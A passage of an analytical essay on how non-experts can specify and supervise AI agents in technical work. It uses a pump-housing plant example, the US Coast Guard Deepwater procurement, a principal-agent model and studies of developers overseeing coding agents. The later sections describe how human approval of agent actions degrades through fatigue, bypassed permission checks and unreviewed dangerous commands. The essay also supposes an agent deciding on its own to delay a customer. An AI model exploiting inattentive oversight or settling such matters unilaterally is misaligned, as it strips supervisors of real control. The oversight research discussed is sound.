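An article for a website is also easier to judge than a pump housing. People at IG could read an article and say how good it was, but nobody can see that a casting is brittle by looking at it. The contrast between planning and writing also doesn't carry over well to engineering. Planning an article meant filling in a template with headings and keywords, and most people can tell whether a heading makes sense. In engineering, the early decisions can require the most knowledge. For example, choosing a steel and its heat treatment is harder than loading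 the furnace.

Harmful edits carry over to an unfamiliar field more easily than helpful ones. For example, an agent might propose holding thick castings at temperature for six hours, and a production manager might cut this to four because she is good at spotting wasted furnace time. Her change would look sensible to anyone who plans production, but the centre of a thick casting heats up more slowly than the surface, so the last two hours may have been necessary.

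The marketing specialists' result is more encouraging. They had never written these articles, but they knew what a good one should achieve. Their equivalent at the plant is probably a design engineer who knows which properties the steel must have but has never run a furnace. She may need only a little help to direct the agent's work on heat treatment, and she'd be a safer choice than the operations manager.

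### What beginners object to

*Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) looks at what makes beginners step in, using journals that 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept of their work with AI. The students rated the AI's output as perfect in 82.2% of 962 recorded exchanges and reported 172 interventions. In 74.4% of the interventions, the student objected that the output didn't suit the task, for example because it was too generic, too complicated or outside the project's scope. Only 16.9% involved an error.

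In the interventions where the journals made the response clear, the students changed the output themselves 51% of the time, changed the instructions 28% of the time and rejected the output 7% of the time. They brought in outside evidence, such as documentation, in only eight of the 172 interventions.

Beginners plausibly know their own project well enough to see when a suggestion doesn't suit it, but don't know the subject well enough to see when a suggestion is false. The operations manager might likewise reject a furnace cycle that clashes with the night shift but accept one that harms the steel. The study can't confirm this explanation. Shakiba and Chaffey did not check the outputs independently, so perhaps few contained errors. Students who reported a flaw also had to describe what they did about it, which gave them a reason to choose "perfect". No experienced engineers kept journals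 for comparison.

Students were also less confident in their judgement when they had noticed minor flaws than when they had found nothing wrong, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. A beginner who sees no problem may therefore feel surer than one who has correctly spotted one, so a plant shouldn't treat a supervisor's confidence as evidence that she has checked the work well.

### Planning before delegating

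More experienced developers are more likely to plan before they let an agent write code. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises his figures. An extra 6.6 years of work experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code and a 1.6-percentage-point higher chance of sending a planning message before asking for code. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. With the older autocompletion feature, however, less experienced developers accepted more.

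*The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's article for Cursor, offers three possible reasons. Experienced developers may be better at using agents, more confident that they can evaluate the code, or working on better-defined tasks. The data don't settle which is right. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. The newsletter reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and designers are unlikely to be better judges of code. People may accept code because they have checked it and found it good, or because they can't see what is wrong with it.

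The difference in planning is also small, at least as measured by messages, but direct observation gives a stronger impression. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 developers at work and surveyed 99, all with at least three years of professional experience. These developers planned the work and actively supervised the agents. They gave them only a few tasks at a time and did not use them for core business logic or complex tasks. The study included no beginners, and agents have improved a lot since, so developers may well hand over more now.

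A beginner can copy the habit of planning but may gain little from it. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, in which the agents resolved more problems with suitable plans but did worse with poor plans than with none. If the manager writes a detailed plan for heat treatment without knowing about embrittlement, the agent may follow her mistakes more closely than it would have followed a vague request.

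### Experiments closer to the factory

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared laypeople and engineers directing AI in mechanical design or industrial control. Studies of AI in mechanical design have involved participants who already know the field. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) involved 20 mechanical designers with at least two years of experience in computer-aided design (CAD). The ten participants in *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), who designed gears for a model wind turbine, had at least three years of CAD experience.

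A small study of clothing with built-in sensors is closer to engineering work, and its result conflicts with that of the experiment at IG. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration in E-Textile Design* (2026), designers decided where to put sensors that track shoulder movement. The AI helped a designer with little background in biomechanics more than one who knew the subject well and whose ideas sometimes conflicted with its suggestions. The best layout made with AI was very similar to the best one a designer made without it. With so few designers, these results could be due to chance. The team could also measure how accurately each layout tracked the shoulder, so a designer didn't need to know biomechanics to find out which one worked. A manager who has no such measurement for her steel can't expect AI to help her in the same way.

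Knowing the field isn't enough either. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed four engineers, each with at least seven years of experience, at AKE Technologies, which programs industrial robots. On two days, eight weeks apart, the engineers did some tasks with an agent and others without, although one engineer missed the second day. They finished 14 of 21 tasks in time without the agent and only 4 of 21 with it. The team lead, who knew which solutions involved AI, also rated the agent-assisted ones lower on average for how well they worked. The agent did well only at writing the many near-identical movements between pairs of positions.

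Much of the problem was how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding a comma, and it kept rewriting large parts of the program and moving away from solutions that had been nearly right. The engineer who used AI almost daily finished two of six tasks with the agent. The one with the most robotics experience, 14 years, finished one, and another with ten years, who rarely or never used AI, finished none. Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered at least as much as experience with robots, but a difference of two tasks to one is weak evidence for that. The company's confidentiality rules also limited the agent to a model that could run on a single local graphics processor, so a leading model might have done much better.

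A larger study, *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general point. The researchers had 93 freelancers do tasks from their own occupations with AI agents. Two of the five agents in the study graded the results, and the researchers used those grades to estimate each worker's skill at collaborating with AI. The most skilled quarter beat the same agents working alone 74% of the time, and the least skilled quarter only 27%. Some of that gap is built in, because the researchers sorted people by the same results they then compared. Still, many people working in their own profession got worse results than an unsupervised agent with a well-written prompt. Workers who knew language models better tended to be more skilled, though the correlation was modest, at about 0.3. The number of messages they sent made no clear difference.

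In the robot study, the engineers also complained that the agent had access only to the code and had no information about the real conditions around the robot. They could tell it what was missing, but someone who had never worked with the robot might not know that anything was missing. All four participants were experienced, so the study can't show how much worse a newcomer would have done.

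## Writing the specification

A specification is where people write down, before work begins, the kind of knowledge that the engineers at AKE Technologies had about their robots. If it leaves something out, the agent has to guess, and a later check may well miss a wrong guess.

### What a specification contains

A specification for technical work needs a purpose, measurable requirements, limits the work may not cross, the standards that apply, and a test for each requirement. The purpose matters because no document covers everything, and an agent that knows why the plant wants a lighter housing can make better choices in cases the instructions don't cover. Without tests, two people can read the same requirement and disagree about whether the work meets it. The *Requirements Checklist* from AcqNotes, a reference site on American defence purchasing, gives four ways to verify a requirement: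 demonstration, analysis, test and inspection.

For a lighter pump housing, the five parts might look like this:

| Part | Example | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Cut freight costs and make the pump easier to install | The operations manager |
| Measurable requirements | At least 20% lighter; holds 100 bar; survives 66,000 starts | The manager for weight and pressure, a design engineer for the number of starts |
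| Limits | Costs no more than the old housing; no wall thinner than a set minimum | The manager for cost, a design engineer for thickness |
| Standards | The rules for pressure equipment and steel castings | Someone who knows which ones apply |
| Tests | Weigh it; fill it with water at 150 bar; pressurise a sample thousands of times | A design engineer chooses them, and a technician can run them |

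The manager can probably write the purpose, the budget and the users' needs better than an engineer could, because she talks to customers and knows what the plant can spend. The other parts require knowing how housings fail. Somebody has to list the ways a housing can break and the combinations of forces it must withstand, such as full pressure while a misaligned pipe pulls on the flange. They also have to set the tolerances, meaning how far each dimension may stray from the drawing. The pump leaks if these are too loose and costs more than necessary to make if they are too tight.

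Conventions that everyone in the trade takes for granted are even harder to specify. Customers rarely tell a foundry to clean the moulding sand out of a casting, because every foundry does it. An agent has probably learned many such conventions from what engineers have written, but it may not know which ones this plant depends on.

### How the US Coast Guard bought a fleet

In the Deepwater programme, the largest purchase in its history, the US Coast Guard left the expert parts of the specification to the seller. The programme was meant to replace or modernise the ships and aircraft the service uses far from shore. In June 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, as "system integrator", the firm that decides what to build and makes the pieces work together. The estimated cost was $17 billion over 30 years, and the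 estimate rose to $24 billion after the attacks of September 2001 added to the Coast Guard's duties.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had called the approach "risky" in 2001. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008), the Coast Guard hired an integrator partly because it lacked the expertise to manage such a large purchase. It gave the integrator broad goals, such as intercepting illegal migrants, and the integrator set the specifications for each ship and aircraft. Officials told GAO that the Coast Guard could not reject any single part of the proposal because the integrator had priced it as a package. The Coast Guard had also exempted the programme from its usual purchasing procedure, which would have linked each specification to a mission requirement.

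The Coast Guard initially had 1,175 detailed standards for its cutters, as it calls its larger ships, prepared with the American Bureau of Shipping, an independent body that sets rules for ship design. Then it asked the competing bidders for comments. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Acquisition of the National Security Cutter* (2007), an audit by the Coast Guard's parent department, found that the service had turned 998 of the standards into "guidance". Bidders could replace these with their own standards without approval, and the winner could certify its own compliance with many of them.

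### What the Coast Guard received

Nobody had checked the requirements for the Long-Range Interceptor, a 36-foot boat carried and launched by larger cutters, against the Coast Guard's needs. The integrator proposed a top speed of 45 knots, which officials later told GAO was unrealistic and faster than any mission required. The specified fuel tank was too small for the boat's promised range of 400 nautical miles. Fixing this and other faults, such as a weak electrical system, raised the price of design and production from $744,621 to almost $3 million. The boat was also too heavy for the new cutter's launching gear. Workers had fitted a rail to help the boat reach 45 knots, but they had to remove it because it obstructed the launch.

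The patrol boats had the opposite problem, because their requirements left out too much. The Coast Guard planned to lengthen 49 old boats from 110 to 123 feet and fit new electronics. The contract required a video surveillance system but didn't specify how much of the surroundings it had to cover, so the contractor complied by installing four cameras that left blind spots. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) criticised this, although the Coast Guard considered the cameras adequate in combination with an intrusion alarm. The contract also required "shielded" cable without specifying the braided metal shield that security guidance recommended to keep secret signals from leaking out. The contractor complied by using cable with a foil shield. Later tests found no leaks, so this omission seems to have done no harm.

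A layperson could have prevented the blind spots by writing "cameras must cover every direction". Hardly any layperson would have known to write "braided".

The hulls were a more serious failure. The decks cracked and the hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard stopped the work after eight boats, for which it had paid about $78 million, according to Insurance Journal (2015). It took all eight out of service in November 2006. The contract did cover hull strength, but according to the Department of Justice's *Bollinger Shipyards Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Suit*, the government alleged that the shipyard had calculated the strength three times and handed over only the highest figure, which was twice the true one. Bollinger paid $8.5 million to settle the case without admitting liability.

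Help was available from Scott Sampson, a US Navy naval architect who knew that hulls had buckled after the Navy lengthened some of its own boats in a similar way. Government Executive's *Out of Its Depth* reports that he estimated Navy engineering support would cost about $42,000, and that a Coast Guard colleague's superiors turned down the request for it.

The most expensive ship, the National Security Cutter, had a problem with metal fatigue. The contract required a ship that could spend 230 days a year underway for 30 years. Engineers at the Coast Guard warned from December 2002 that the structure would not last that long, but the contract gave them only an advisory role, and the Coast Guard authorised construction in June 2004. A Navy study later confirmed most of their concerns. In May 2006 the programme's managers told the head of the Coast Guard that several critical parts of the structure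 had predicted fatigue lives of less than three years.

The Coast Guard told the DHS Office of Inspector General that the ship would last its 30 years once strengthened, and that everyone had understood the 230 days as days away from home port, only 185 of them underway. The auditors pointed out that a ship could meet that definition while tied up in another harbour. Because one word was left undefined, the two readings differ by 1,350 days at sea for each ship over 30 years.

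Expertise alone was not enough in the case of the cutter. The Coast Guard had people who understood the problem, and the contract included the requirement they cared about, but they lacked the authority to stop the work. A plant that hires a metallurgist but lets the agent override her comments would be in the same position.

### What else went wrong

In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over the integrator's role. It put its own project managers in charge, gave its engineers formal authority over technical standards and began to buy ships through separate competitions. Even so, the first National Security Cutter arrived in May 2008, before the service had determined whether the ship's planned capabilities would meet its needs. FCW's *Beyond Deepwater* quotes a later written statement by the Coast Guard's chief acquisition officer: "we ceded too much responsibility to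 the contractor".

Missing expertise was one of several problems. New duties after September 2001 were one of the main reasons the cutter's cost rose, and Hurricane Katrina damaged the ship during construction. The old patrol boats were already severely corroded. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) found that the teams meant to oversee the contractor were understaffed and kept changing members. The integrator's two owners could also decide whether to supply equipment themselves or let other firms compete for it.

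The incentives were weak too. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2007) reports that the integrator received between 87% and 92% of its possible performance fees in each of the first four years, more than $16 million in all, despite documented problems with schedule, cost and performance.

Some of Deepwater went better. In January 2007, seven of the ten types of ship and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule. That figure needs careful reading because the seven include the National Security Cutter and the Long-Range Interceptor. Three of the other five were upgrades to aircraft that the Coast Guard already flew. The Coast Guard may have found those easier to specify, or upgrades may be easier in general.

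The problems continued after the Coast Guard took back control. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard's OPC program plagued by growing delays and costs* describes design trouble on a later ship, the Offshore Patrol Cutter. So Deepwater is good evidence that a buyer can get what it ordered and still not get what it needs, but it doesn't show how much of the damage more expertise would have prevented.

### A lighter housing that cracks

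Suppose the operations manager at the pump-housing plant asks the agent to make a housing at least 20% lighter while keeping its 100 bar rating. Both requirements are sensible, and she can check them. The agent thins the wall from 20 mm to 14 mm.

If the housing is roughly a tube, the stress in its wall is σ = *pr*/*t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the wall thickness. With a radius of 200 mm and a pressure of 100 bar (10 megapascals, or MPa), thinning the wall from 20 mm to 14 mm raises the stress from 100 MPa to about 143 MPa. The plant tests each housing once at one and a half times its rated pressure, which raises the stress in the thinner wall to about 214 MPa. The steel doesn't start to deform permanently until 250 MPa, so the thinner housing passes.

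But the pressure stretches the wall each time the pump starts, and the wall relaxes each time it stops. These cycles gradually turn tiny flaws in the casting into cracks. For such cracks in steel, the number of cycles a part survives falls roughly with the cube of the stress. The new housing therefore survives only (14/20)³, or about 34%, of the starts the old one would. If the old housing would have lasted 30 years at six starts a day, the new one would crack after about ten. It could crack even sooner, because thinning the wall raises the stress more where the wall bends.

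The agent has met every written requirement, but nobody wrote down a fatigue life because the 20 mm wall was thick enough to provide one. An old design that works often meets unwritten requirements, which are easy to miss when somebody changes it. Even a non-expert can ask what else the old part did before she lets an agent replace it.

### Asking the agent what is missing

The manager shouldn't rely on the agent to raise fatigue without being asked, though a capable one might well do so. Before the design work starts, she can ask it which of the usual requirements for a pump housing she hasn't mentioned. A good list would probably include fatigue, corrosion, forces from the connected pipes, sudden temperature changes, and flanges that stay flat enough to seal. Nobody appears to have measured how complete such lists are, but asking takes very little time, and it is much easier to recognise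 an important requirement on a list than to think of it unaided.

The list is more useful if the agent has to explain each item. NASA advises its engineers to give a rationale for every requirement, including any assumptions, and to confirm those assumptions before finalizing the requirement. This helps a non-expert because some of the assumptions will be about her own business, and she can check those.

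For example, the agent might propose that the housing survive 11,000 starts, assuming that customers start the pump once a day for 30 years. The thin-walled housing would pass easily, since it would survive about 22,500. But the manager knows, or can find out by phoning a few customers, that customers start their pumps six times a day. By correcting the figure to about 66,000 starts, which the thin-walled housing would not survive, she catches a fatigue problem without knowing any metallurgy.

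She would have more trouble with an assumption that no casting contains a flaw deeper than 2 mm. Whether that is true depends on how the foundry pours the steel and what its X-ray inspections can detect. If the plant has just begun to X-ray only one casting in twenty, the assumption may no longer hold, and she would need working knowledge of castings to recognize that.

Accepting every item on the list to be safe can make the design worse. The interceptor's 45-knot requirement, for example, added equipment that made the boat harder to launch. A housing built to survive every load the agent can think of might be heavier than the old one. The manager also can't tell what the list has left out. A second agent might find some gaps, but it could easily share the first one's mistaken assumptions. A design engineer should therefore go through the list, which takes far less of her time than writing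 the specification from scratch.

### When to leave it loose

A longer specification is not always better, because each instruction about how to do the work rules out other ways of doing it. The *Checklist* from ÉTS, an engineering school in Montreal, asks writers to justify any requirement that limits the design options. If the manager had written "thin the wall to 14 mm", she would have ruled out a thicker wall with lighter flanges, which might have saved as much weight and lasted longer.

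A loose specification works well when the supervisor knows the goal and the agent can work out how to reach it. For example, the manager at the plant can ask the agent for a schedule that ships every order by its promised date at the lowest energy cost and leaves eight hours a week for furnace maintenance. She understands each of these requirements and can soon tell if the schedule is bad.

Deepwater seemed to fit this description, since the Coast Guard knew its missions and the contractors knew how to build ships. But GAO said that giving a contractor more discretion increases the buyer's need for "well-defined outcomes at the outset". "Intercept illegal migrants" doesn't specify how many boats, how far from shore or in what weather. The programme's overall goals were effectiveness, low cost of ownership and satisfied users, but according to GAO, the Coast Guard had not begun to measure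 the integrator's performance against any of them more than a year and a half into the contract. A specification can leave the means open only if it defines the result precisely. This applies even when checking is perfect, because a machine-checked proof establishes only the statement that somebody wrote down.

No specification will be complete on the first attempt. Michael DeKort, the Lockheed Martin manager who reported many of the patrol boats' faults, told Congress it was impractical to expect "an ironclad set of requirements". In software, a late correction can be easy, as it was when Sumner changed a rule for Bun and had the agents regenerate the files. It is much harder to correct a finished hull, or a thousand housings that customers have already installed.

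For physical work, the manager needs to know which parts of the specification are still guesses when the plant starts casting. NASA recommends entering a best estimate for an unknown value, marked "to be resolved", with the reason, the person responsible and a deadline. At the plant, the entry might be "66,000 starts, estimated from three customers; design engineer to confirm before the first casting".

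## Choosing how closely to direct the work

Every specification leaves some choices open, and many of them come up only after the work has started. An agent designing the lighter pump housing has to choose where to put stiffening ribs and what to do if the weight target conflicts with the delivery date. The operations manager can make these choices herself, ask to approve them, or leave them to the agent.

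Over-direction is supervision so close that it blocks better decisions by the agent or uses up the supervisor's attention. Under-direction is supervision so loose that the agent settles matters the supervisor should have settled, or errors go unnoticed. A supervisor can easily make both mistakes on the same day. Suppose the manager approves every change to the order of furnace loads, sixty times a shift, while the agent decides by itself that a customer can wait an extra week because this saves electricity. Tightening control over everything would leave her even less time to think about customers, while loosening it would let the agent make more decisions about them.

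A supervisor is probably over-directing if the agent often stands idle waiting for her, if she approves almost everything it asks about, or if the work gets worse after her changes. The robot engineers at AKE Technologies, who asked their agent to make every change down to a comma, showed some of these signs. She is more likely to be under-directing if she learns about a choice only from its results, or if the agent has answered the same question differently in two places. Signs of under-directing are harder to see, especially for a supervisor who can't recognise a bad choice.

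### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists have modeled this problem for human employees. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who approves whatever her staff propose has only formal authority.

In the model, a supervisor and an employee must choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody should pick one blindly. Each person can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The supervisor learns everything with probability *E* and nothing otherwise, and the employee does so with probability *e*. The supervisor's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the employee's is worth *b* to him. Their interests overlap only in part, so his favourite project brings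 her *αB* on average, and hers brings him *βb*. *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests align.

Suppose the supervisor keeps the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the employee is informed, she accepts his proposal, since *αB* is better than nothing and a blind choice would be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Writing *c*(*E*) and *k*(*e*) for the cost of each person's effort, their payoffs are:

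- Supervisor: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *c*(*E*)
- Employee: *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *k*(*e*)

Each of them keeps studying the projects until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in:

- Supervisor: (1 − *αe*)*B* = *c*′(*E*)
- Employee: (1 − *E*)*b* = *k*′(*e*)

The supervisor's condition implies that she looks into a decision more carefully when more is at stake, when she and the employee want different things, or when he is unlikely to have the answer. The employee's condition implies that over-direction makes him search less for good projects. His proposal matters only when she hasn't found the answer herself, which happens with probability 1 − *E*, so the more likely she is to find it, the less he gains by searching.

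She could encourage him by giving him the right to decide. Her payoff then becomes *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *c*(*E*), because she gets her favourite only when he doesn't know what to do. The conditions change to (1 − *e*)*B* = *c*′(*E*) for her and (1 − *βE*)*b* = *k*′(*e*) for him, so he puts in more effort and she puts in less. But she has to accept his choice even when she knows a better one.

With both efforts held fixed, the right to overrule is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B* to her, which is the difference between her two payoffs. This value shrinks towards zero as *E* does. An uninformed supervisor loses almost nothing by giving up the right, because she could not use it.

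### An informed and an uninformed supervisor

To illustrate how much this matters at the pump-housing plant, suppose the best option is worth 100 points to the manager and *α* is 0.8, so the other side's favourite is worth 80 to her. *E*, her chance of knowing the best option, depends on her training, so she cannot choose it on the day. Suppose it is 90% in scheduling and 10% in heat treatment.

As in the model, an employee's effort falls as hers rises, with *e* = 0.9(1 − *E*). An AI agent might find a good option 90% of the time no matter how closely she supervises it. The table doesn't account for the burden of her own effort, and it adds a supervisor with some training in heat treatment.

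| Supervisor | Chance she knows best (*E*) | Result with an employee | Result with an AI agent | Value of the right to overrule the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, on heat treatment | 10% | 68.3 | 74.8 | 1.8 |
| Manager with some training | 30% | 65.3 | 80.4 | 5.4 |
| Manager, on scheduling | 90% | 90.7 | 97.2 | 16.2 |

In heat treatment, the AI's proposal goes through 81% of the time, the manager makes her own choice 10% of the time, and nobody has an answer in the remaining 9%. Her formal authority is the same as in scheduling, but it is worth only about a ninth as much.

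In the employee column, the result gets worse when the manager goes from knowing little to knowing something, because her added knowledge doesn't make up for the initiative the employee loses. This drop depends on the numbers, and it disappears if *α* is 0.5. With an AI whose effort stays the same, more knowledge always helps her.

### Where an AI agent differs from an employee

The main question in applying the model is whether an agent's effort does stay the same. The employee tries less hard because he likes getting his way and expects his boss to overrule him. An agent probably tries just as hard after the manager has refused its last five proposals. But she can still miss good ideas by directing it closely. If she dictates a furnace cycle, the agent has no reason to work out alternatives. She can avoid most of this loss by asking for several options before she states her own preference,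 though this would be a poor way to motivate an employee if she then always picked her own.

The difference also changes how many subordinates a manager should have. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm should give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because staff take more initiative when they know their boss is too busy to interfere. If AI agents don't need that encouragement, overloading a manager only means she knows less about each decision.

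Congruence also applies to AI, but the model may be too optimistic about it. It assumes that the agent's favourite project is worth something to the supervisor on average, so she does well to accept it when she is uninformed. But some proposals, such as slow cooling after tempering, could be worse than doing nothing. In a footnote on a similar case, Aghion and Tirole point out that a supervisor who knows only that one of the options is harmful can still use her authority to demand evidence that the agent isn't proposing it. The evidence has to be "hard", meaning that she can verify it herself. An impact-test result is fairly hard evidence, unlike the agent's written assurance that the steel will be tough enough.

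The supervisor in the model also knows when she is uninformed, but real people, like the technology specialists who edited articles at IG Group, often don't. The model therefore leaves out what may be the most harmful kind of over-direction, a confident correction that makes the work worse.

Some kinds of control don't discourage initiative, even in people. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models in which everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking produces better behaviour. A rule that no furnace at the plant may exceed a set temperature is this kind of control. It takes little effort to enforce, and the agent can still look for the best cycle below the limit.

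### Civil servants in Nigeria, Ghana and Pakistan

Studies of government offices suggest that directing staff too closely does real damage. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared management practices in the Nigerian civil service with independent engineering assessments of how far 4,700 public projects had been completed. Organisations that gave their staff more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those with more incentives and monitoring completed less. In a working-paper version, one standard deviation more autonomy went with completion rates 18% higher, and one standard deviation more incentives and monitoring went with rates 14% lower.

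These are correlations. An organisation whose projects keep failing may respond by monitoring its staff more closely, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring did no harm.

*Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2021), a follow-up in Ghana, used records of more than 3,600 tasks in 45 organisations. Task completion was again higher where there was more autonomy and less monitoring, but the link with monitoring was less negative for tasks that were clearly defined beforehand. This fits the contrast between enforcing a known limit and second-guessing a judgement. It also suggests that close supervision is less harmful when the work is well specified.

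*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) provides the best evidence on cause and effect, from an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers buy everyday supplies for government offices, and government accountants have to approve the purchases. The researchers gave some officers more autonomy, including cash for small purchases and a fixed list of the documents an accountant could demand. Others received performance pay, a third group received both, and a control group received neither.

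Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where the accountant did not cause such delays. The harm from requiring approval therefore depended on who gave it.

A slow approver would delay an AI agent too, since the wait doesn't depend on motivation. But the officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, and there is no reason to expect an agent to do the same. The experiment also concerned goods like stationery, whose price and quality researchers could compare directly, so it supports letting an agent order printer paper but provides little evidence about letting one choose an alloy.

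### How developers direct agents

The developers in a Microsoft study gave much of their direction before the agent started. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 people who used programming agents at least weekly, 12 of them at Microsoft. Some had a file of standing instructions in each project and constantly improved it. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others used the default settings.

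Then they planned the work with the agent. They asked it why it wanted to divide the program in a certain way, corrected the plan, and cut the job into pieces small enough to test separately. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the few crucial lines himself and let it do the rest. Another had learned to plan jointly after an agent he left alone made an important technical decision in one part of the project, made a different one hours later, and produced what he called a "hodgepodge".

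This division of labour seems to be common, since users of Claude Code make about 70% of planning decisions, by Anthropic's count. It also makes sense, because changing course later was difficult. One developer said an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so he had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The developers rarely watched their agents at work.

The developers found it hard to judge how specific to be. One gave the example of requesting a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes this literally will write a program that can handle only that break, whereas a good programmer would let the user set how long to stop. Other developers caught themselves explaining the obvious, such as which programming language to use. The developers couldn't always tell in advance how much guidance an agent needed, or when guiding it would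 take more effort than it saved.

Most of the developers directed agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, and another approved every line of code that other systems would depend on. But they also tended to trust agents more in areas they knew less about. One shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, although agents can share a mistake. If this is typical, people direct AI most loosely in the fields where they are least able to notice an error.

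Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced users at well-funded companies in the summer of 2025, when developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Someone directing a week of work by a thousand agents would have to rely even more on the plan.

### From approving each step to interrupting

People let an agent do more without approval as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

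Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Experience here also means experience with Claude Code, not with the work itself.

People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and to change the requirements in only 5%. They could presumably have put some of the missing context in the instructions. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

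Answering questions like these lets a supervisor direct the work with little attention, because the agent asks only where it has found a real choice. But an agent can't ask about a problem it hasn't recognised. If it treats slow cooling as an ordinary way to reduce warping, it will never ask the manager about it.

People don't seem to supervise agents most closely where it matters most. When agents worked through Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on very simple tasks but only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, partly because complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Only 0.8% of actions in the same data appeared to be irreversible, so a supervisor who could identify those would have far fewer decisions to review.

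### Why people approve without reading

Asking people for approval too often makes each approval a less reliable check, because they gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They may still be reading the requests carefully, because most are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve. But they might stop reading if they rarely catch anything. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user has to read for about five and a half hours, on average, to catch one dangerous command. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the supervisor's gain from becoming informed, (1 − *αe*)*B*, shrinks as the agent gets better,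 so even a sensible supervisor checks a good agent less.

An experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do programming work with Claude Code, and at some point in each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

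Developers at work could well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and may have suspected that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain unless frequent requests wear people down. Even the early figure is low, which suggests many testers never read the requests closely.

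When the software requests permission too often, many users turn the requests off and end up directing the work too little. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that automatically allowed some commands, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

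People treat plans very differently from commands. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections were probably requests for changes, but users seem to have read the plans they rejected. Plans come up less often than commands, and they concern what the user is trying to achieve, which the user knows better than anyone. Many users can't judge a command, such as one that deletes temporary files, even when they read it, because it concerns how to achieve that goal.

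### Deciding case by case

A review is worth doing if it saves more on average than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposal is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer would recognise a bad proposal, and *L* the loss if it went ahead. The review saves *pdL* on average. Its cost comes from the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good proposals she spoils by mistake.

Here is how that might look at the plant, again with invented figures:

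| Review | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reads tonight's furnace schedule | 5% | 90% | $2,000 | $90 | $15 |
| Manager approves each of 20 furnace loads separately | 5% | 90% | $100 per load | $4.50 per load | $6 per load |
| Manager approves slow cooling | 5% | 0% | $500,000 | $0 | $15 |
| Metallurgist reviews slow cooling | 5% | 90% | $500,000 | $22,500 | $1,000 |

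The manager should read the schedule as a whole, because splitting it into twenty requests costs more than it saves, and probably also lowers *d* once she tires of them. Her approval of slow cooling is worthless, even though the stake is enormous, because she would be looking at warping and hardness. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the larger differences would remain even if the estimates were far off. If the chance that slow cooling is a mistake were a tenth as high, the metallurgist's review would still save more than twice what it costs.

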